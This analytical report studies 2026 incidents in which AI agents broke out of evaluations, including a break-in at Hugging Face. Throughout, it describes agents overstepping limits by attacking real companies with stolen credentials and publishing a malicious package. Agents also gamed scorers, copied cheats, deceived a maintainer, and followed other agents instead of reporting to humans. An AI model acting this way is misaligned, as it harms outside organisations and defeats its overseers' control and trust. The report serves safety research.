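Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. A single example greatly increased cheating in several models. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases without an accepted cheat in the record and in 86% with one, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%.

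Marking the cheat as rejected helped, but many agents still copied it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats, about a third, went on to cheat themselves. A single line reporting that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations, and the results partly support both. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Or the cheat may give them a method that works when every honest attempt has failed, which would explain why they also copied rejected cheats. Knowing that honest attempts have failed also seems to have an effect of its own. Agents were somewhat more likely to cheat after seeing six honest teammates fail (14%, compared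 with 0% when the record was empty), even though nobody had shown them how.

In simulated networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of the work was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, the overall cheating rate had risen from 11% to 30%. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate was 12%.

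Warnings worked best before anyone had approved the cheat. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

#### How far this applies to July

Like the agents in these teams, agents on the message board could see that others had stopped trying to solve their tasks as intended, and they could see methods that worked. By the time most of them joined the attack, somebody had already reproduced the first break-in and posted the instructions. Vaid's results make it more believable that seeing other agents do this was itself one reason they joined.

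These experiments are weaker evidence about how far such influence can go. Cheating in them meant writing a few lines of code that satisfied a faulty test, and it harmed nobody. Breaking into a company is much more serious, and a model that readily copies a cheat might refuse to do it. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so his high rates measure how cheating spreads once it exists, not how often an agent starts it.

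The habit did not always last. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat the first time, 70% cheated again. The rate was 32% among agents that had started with an empty record, and 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Much of the influence seems to depend on what an agent has in its current context, so clearing the message board in time might reduce cheating.

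Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It evidently understood the fault, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why it didn't cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but he notes that another group found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from its teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When the task was solvable

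In some of AISI's July runs, the agent had everything it needed to complete the task and still went outside the exercise, which suggests that impossible tasks are not the main cause.

This counts against a simple version of the explanation, though perhaps not against a slightly broader one. An agent may fail at a task that the testers know is solvable, and once it has tried everything it can think of, it is in much the same position as if no solution existed. Being stuck may therefore matter more than being given a broken task. If so, repairing faulty tasks will prevent only some of this behaviour, because tests of maximum ability have to include tasks that the model can't yet do.

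The differences between models are harder to explain by circumstances. Five of the seven models in AISI's test stayed within bounds, although they had the same open connection and presumably got stuck too. OpenAI has attributed its own incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. The full combination may well be rare, but the separate elements were fairly common by the summer of 2026. Agents had been improvising message boards in training since May, and AISI's agents reached real people without any large group to encourage them.

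The model's instructions and the software around it may have mattered as much as its training. In later tests, some of them preliminary, OpenAI kept the hacking tasks but used the software and standing instructions from its products. Attacks on infrastructure could then fall more than 100-fold. The instructions for Codex, its coding product, encourage models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, whereas research models usually get shorter, more generic instructions. If the result holds up, telling a model how to behave can largely suppress a habit even after training has strengthened it.

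OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so outsiders can't tell which caused the reduction. Its figure is for how far the rate "can" drop, which may be the best of several results. Even a large reduction might leave enough agents to start an attack. A hundredfold drop, applied crudely to the 700 or so agents in the July attack, would leave about seven, and single agents made several of the most important discoveries in that attack. But seven agents would have had far fewer others to copy or recruit, so the effect on a group could be larger than the average reduction.

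OpenAI also does not name the model it tested. It had stopped running the internal research model by 25 July, less than a week after it discovered the attack, so the hundredfold drop may well have been measured on other models, not the one that did most of the damage.

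## Did the models know they were out of bounds, and whose goal were they serving?

Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then attacked it anyway. It is less clear whether the Claude models knew they were out of bounds. One knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, while two others convinced themselves that the internet was a simulation. Nothing published so far shows a model with a long-term aim of its own. Nearly everything the models did served the test they were taking or, at OpenAI, the tests of other agents.

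Whether a model knows it is out of bounds or is confused about where it is affects what developers should do next. Clearer information might stop a confused model, but it won't stop one that understands and carries on.

### What OpenAI's agents wrote about the limits of their task

Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier on 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended. The investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but gave reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

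OpenAI published a similar passage, in which an agent called using a leaked login "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to its goal of finding a solution. These agents had less excuse for confusion than the Claude models. They had broken through OpenAI's controls to reach the internet, so they had little reason to think that someone had built it for the exercise.

The sample is small, and it came from an early set of transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. We therefore can't use it to estimate what share of the 700 or so attackers had such thoughts. But it does show that not all of them were simply confused.

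Refusals were rare. One agent found another's malicious uploads, recognised them as an attack and decided not to take part. A second found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It declined to use the key on ethical grounds, but kept exploring with stolen credentials.

The agents were also oddly selective about what they refused to do. The agent that vetoed an email to a dataset's owner did so because it considered the message social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had asked for permission obeyed. Yet both were working in a group that used stolen logins and would soon break into the company's servers. Training may have taught the model to avoid particular acts, such as manipulating people, without giving it an equally strong aversion to breaking into computers.

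No agent told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to report what was going on or thought about doing so, and found between three and six that briefly considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. A few turned to the message board instead, including an agent that found a private key in some logs and asked the other agents to contain the leak. They treated the board as an authority, although it was made up of agents in the same position.

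Ethical doubts therefore had little effect on how many took part. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers. Participation then climbed quickly to more than 90% as the attack became more promising, even though it was no more permissible than before.

### What the Claude models believed

For its September account, Anthropic read what the models had written and also ran experiments. Researchers restarted a run from a chosen point, changed something in the record, and counted how often the model still went ahead. They also interrupted runs to ask the model questions.

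Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users. When researchers questioned it at various points in the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the target was a real operating company, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. It usually guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise, because the site was reachable and had the right name. It hardly ever checked this guess, questioning who owned the system or had given permission in only 1.5% of reruns. Yet it could work out that it had no permission when prompted, and conceded this every time researchers asked who exactly had authorised it and whether that covered a company's live system.

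According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' genuine security certificates, and it took the date on the machines, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment. From then on, it interpreted new evidence to fit this belief. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters.

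To test whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly said so for only about 1%.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge the danger as it went on. Shortly after it chose to publish the malicious package, when stopping would have been easiest, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package, more than a thousand actions later.

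Anthropic's internal research model took the question more seriously, using about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether the internet was real. Some of the signs were misleading, such as a missing well-known public storage location and some implausibly fast replies. But like Mythos 5, the model was biased toward concluding that the internet was not real. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while a fresh copy put the share at 66%. When researchers replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted its bias when they challenged it.

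The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in about 1%.

#### What made them stop

The restarted runs show which facts affected each model's behaviour:

| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model did |
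| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real site in about 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Added strong signs that the internet was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
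| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never published by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the scope just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
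| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was simulated | Stopped in 0% |

Opus 4.7 already thought its target was real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but whether it had permission did. Mythos 5 acted as though any doubt allowed it to continue, and it stopped publishing only when the researchers left no room for doubt. The scope reminders lost more than half their effect after just three turns of the model's own activity, which is worrying for runs that last thousands of turns.

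The research model's decision to stop recurred in only 5.5% of the ten-action reruns, but that rate alone doesn't show how long it would have continued. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a roughly even chance of stopping within 120. But if it tended to decide the same way each time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to how the model behaves.

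#### The mixed picture at AISI

AISI's agents knew they had internet access, but they may not have known that the people they met there were real. AISI describes its analysis of this so far as a "mixed picture".

The agent that invented a reviewer and edited its earlier activity clearly expected someone to read that activity. This doesn't show it thought the reader was real, because a model playing a part in a simulation might also lie to a simulated maintainer.

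Anthropic later found something like this in simulations that reproduced parts of its own incidents and AISI's. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In about three quarters of those, it seemed to treat everything around it as fake. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. It never took such an action after writing that both the computers and the people were real. AISI's agent may also have treated only the computers as real, but nobody has shown this.

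### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A model's account of its own beliefs can change with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read (27% versus 13%). In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when the researchers asked why it was going ahead at all.

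When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its plans in only 7%. When it took back an admission, at least one of its two answers can't have been an honest report of what it believed. Even so, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using tools that translate it into text. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of them the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But the translations sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

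The experiments with edited records are more informative because they test what changes a model's behaviour without relying on its explanation. But the rerun model starts from a long record of its own misbehaviour, and may continue partly for that reason. Anthropic also used AI graders for most of the counting, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

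Nobody could run such experiments on OpenAI's internal research model, so its transcripts are the only evidence. There is some reason to take its admissions seriously. The agents expected a scorer to read their actions but seemed oddly unconcerned that it might also read their reasoning, and an agent that isn't writing for an audience has less reason to confess to something it doesn't believe. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that doctored their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. They suspect this is because OpenAI avoids training on its models' chains of thought.

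Still, safety training may have taught the model to write sentences such as "this is out of scope" without their having much influence on what it does next. The transcripts are also in shorthand, and Wijk and colleagues were sometimes unsure what a passage meant.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The best figures on motives come from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits, between about 8:00 and 9:00 UTC on 11 July. AI analysts working for Wijk and colleagues labelled every motive that each agent expressed, so most agents count more than once:

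| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting a target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

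These figures conflict less than they seem to with OpenAI's emphasis on the search for solutions. 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts, so at least 86 were interested in both.

The disagreement is over which motive came first. The AI analysts judged that understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. These labels are rough and the categories overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt might reveal either a solution or how the scorer had treated that attempt. The figures also describe agents that joined after the attack had begun, and those that started it may have had different motives.

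The distinction matters because an agent looking for a solution doesn't have an answer yet, while an agent studying the scorer may already have one and be trying to get it accepted, if necessary by misleading the scorer about where the answer came from.

Many of the agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. The agent that first ran its own commands on a production server, and then became a main coordinator, had hoped to find other agents' records. It reasoned that even failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left to help the "broader ecosystem". This is a weak reason for breaking into a company, which suggests that the agents didn't need to expect much benefit before they went ahead.

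### Whose goal was it?

Four explanations could fit this behaviour: the models believed everything was simulated, they were pursuing the task, they were pursuing a high score, or they had taken on the goals of other agents. The incidents don't all have the same explanation.

#### A belief that everything was simulated

At first sight this fits Mythos 5 and the research model, but it doesn't fit the others. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real, the early Opus 4.6 never mentioned a simulation, and OpenAI's agents discussed Hugging Face as an outside service.

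Even for Mythos 5, the belief that the target wasn't real explains less than the model's own words suggest. If that belief caused the behaviour, weakening it should have changed the behaviour. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. Even if the model still thought the target probably wasn't real, it was willing to risk attacking strangers, which Anthropic reasonably calls reckless.

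The belief that the environment was simulated may have come from training. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of the training episodes for Mythos 5, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. In one episode, it had no payment card, so it bought a ticket with a colleague's. It was right about the simulation each time, but it was also practising an excuse that is dangerous on a real website.

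#### The task or the score

All the developers say their models were trying to complete their tests. OpenAI calls its agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations, and AISI says the same of the deception it saw. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents.

In the Claude cases, it is hard to tell whether the model was trying to complete the task or to get a good score. Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name and searched a real company's records for it. A model would do this whether it cared only about the task or only about being marked correct.

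OpenAI's agents come closer to separating the two. They already had flags that would have passed, but had obtained them by a forbidden route. An agent trying to follow its instructions would have kept working on the intended weakness or reported that it couldn't be done. An agent whose only goal was to get the flag would have stopped. The July agents kept looking for a way to get a forbidden answer accepted, so at that stage many of them were pursuing a pass rather than trying to complete the task as instructed.

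It doesn't follow that the model values reward for its own sake. It may have learned that tasks end with a successful check, and treated passing the check as finishing the task. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog essay written before the detailed reports came out, suggests that such a model would "want" to succeed at its current task, to repeat the kinds of action that had succeeded before, and to gain abilities useful for success in general. The 66 agents interested in credentials or infrastructure of any kind fit the last of these motives.

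An experiment by Anthropic supports a link between such attacks and training that rewards cheating. Researchers built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a task that had no honest solution and a message board where earlier agents had left instructions. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in conditions that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs.

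This shows that learning to cheat for reward can make a model willing to attack an outsider, although it can't show what goal OpenAI's agents were pursuing. The zeros also call for some caution because they include Mythos 5, which had attacked outsiders in real life and did worst in Anthropic's version of the capture-the-flag incidents. A model's behavior in one simulation is evidently a poor guide to its behavior in another.

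#### Goals taken from other agents

Each Claude model at Irregular worked alone, so other agents' goals can't explain those cases. Other agents' goals clearly played a part at OpenAI, where a quarter of the 100 agents had joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. Many joined whatever work was going on. When one agent discovered the board, it decided that perhaps it should join one of the existing teams.

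The goals the agents picked up were mostly similar to their own. The main project on the board was to find a general way to pass ExploitGym, which would have helped every agent with an impossible task. An agent that took an assignment was therefore usually still working towards a pass, though perhaps for another agent.

Some agents gave up their own chances by running risky experiments for the group, which is hard to explain if an agent cares only about its own score.

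Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed, wrongly, that seeing the flag by a forbidden route had already disqualified them. One still had a very large budget and hesitated, because stopping would help the team but end its own attempt. It concluded that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational.

An agent that expects to fail loses little by sacrificing its run, but it still needs a reason to do so. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it cares only about its own result, it loses 0.02 of a pass and gains nothing, so it should refuse. The others together gain three passes. The agent would accept if it valued another agent's pass at more than 1/150 of its own, so an agent that expects to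 fail needs very little concern for the group to sacrifice its run.

Obedience may also have contributed. One agent promised to run an experiment of this kind, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds. The first agent, which had earlier written, "We should obey collective", decided to go through with it, although Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did. A model that has learned to accept work from a coordinator may not check whether this coordinator has the authority to give orders.

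The agents' concern for the group had limits. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer. It estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its task and less than a 5% chance of being useful. But Wijk and colleagues saw no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and explicit trades of favours were rare. The agents seem to have put their own result first and turned to the group's when their own looked hopeless.

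### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, while admitting that the line between the two isn't sharp. It pointed out that it had misinformed the models about internet access and told them to attack something. It also saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal.

Anthropic withdrew this view in September. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still says that its models had no goal beyond the task, did not work with other agents and did not try to evade oversight.

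The strongest evidence for the change comes from training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and its staff found the version trained without them much more usable. It chose that version, a decision it now calls a mistake.

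In a later comparison, researchers took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more tasks of this sort. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen. A misconfigured network explains how the model reached PyPI but not this difference in scores, so the model's readiness to excuse itself depended at least partly on how Anthropic had trained it.

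OpenAI called its agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and named four patterns: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. None of these requires a model with plans of its own, so the two companies now largely agree. Their earlier disagreement was partly about what "misalignment" means. Neither company has found a model with a separate agenda, but both have found models doing harm that the developer didn't want and that the model had the information to avoid. A broader definition that includes such harm seems more useful here, since the organisations that the models broke into were harmed even if the models were only trying to pass a test.

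Much of OpenAI's response consists of stronger isolation and closer monitoring, which would keep such agents away from other people's systems or catch them sooner, but wouldn't make them less willing to attack. OpenAI has also sped up its alignment training, which does address that willingness. But since isolation and monitoring could also reduce the number of successful break-ins, a fall in that number wouldn't by itself show that the models had become better behaved.

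One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the two kinds of failure can't be fully separated. Researchers replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty, by giving a valid reason, if a fault had made the task impossible. When they started the replay from the point where the model found that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of attempts.
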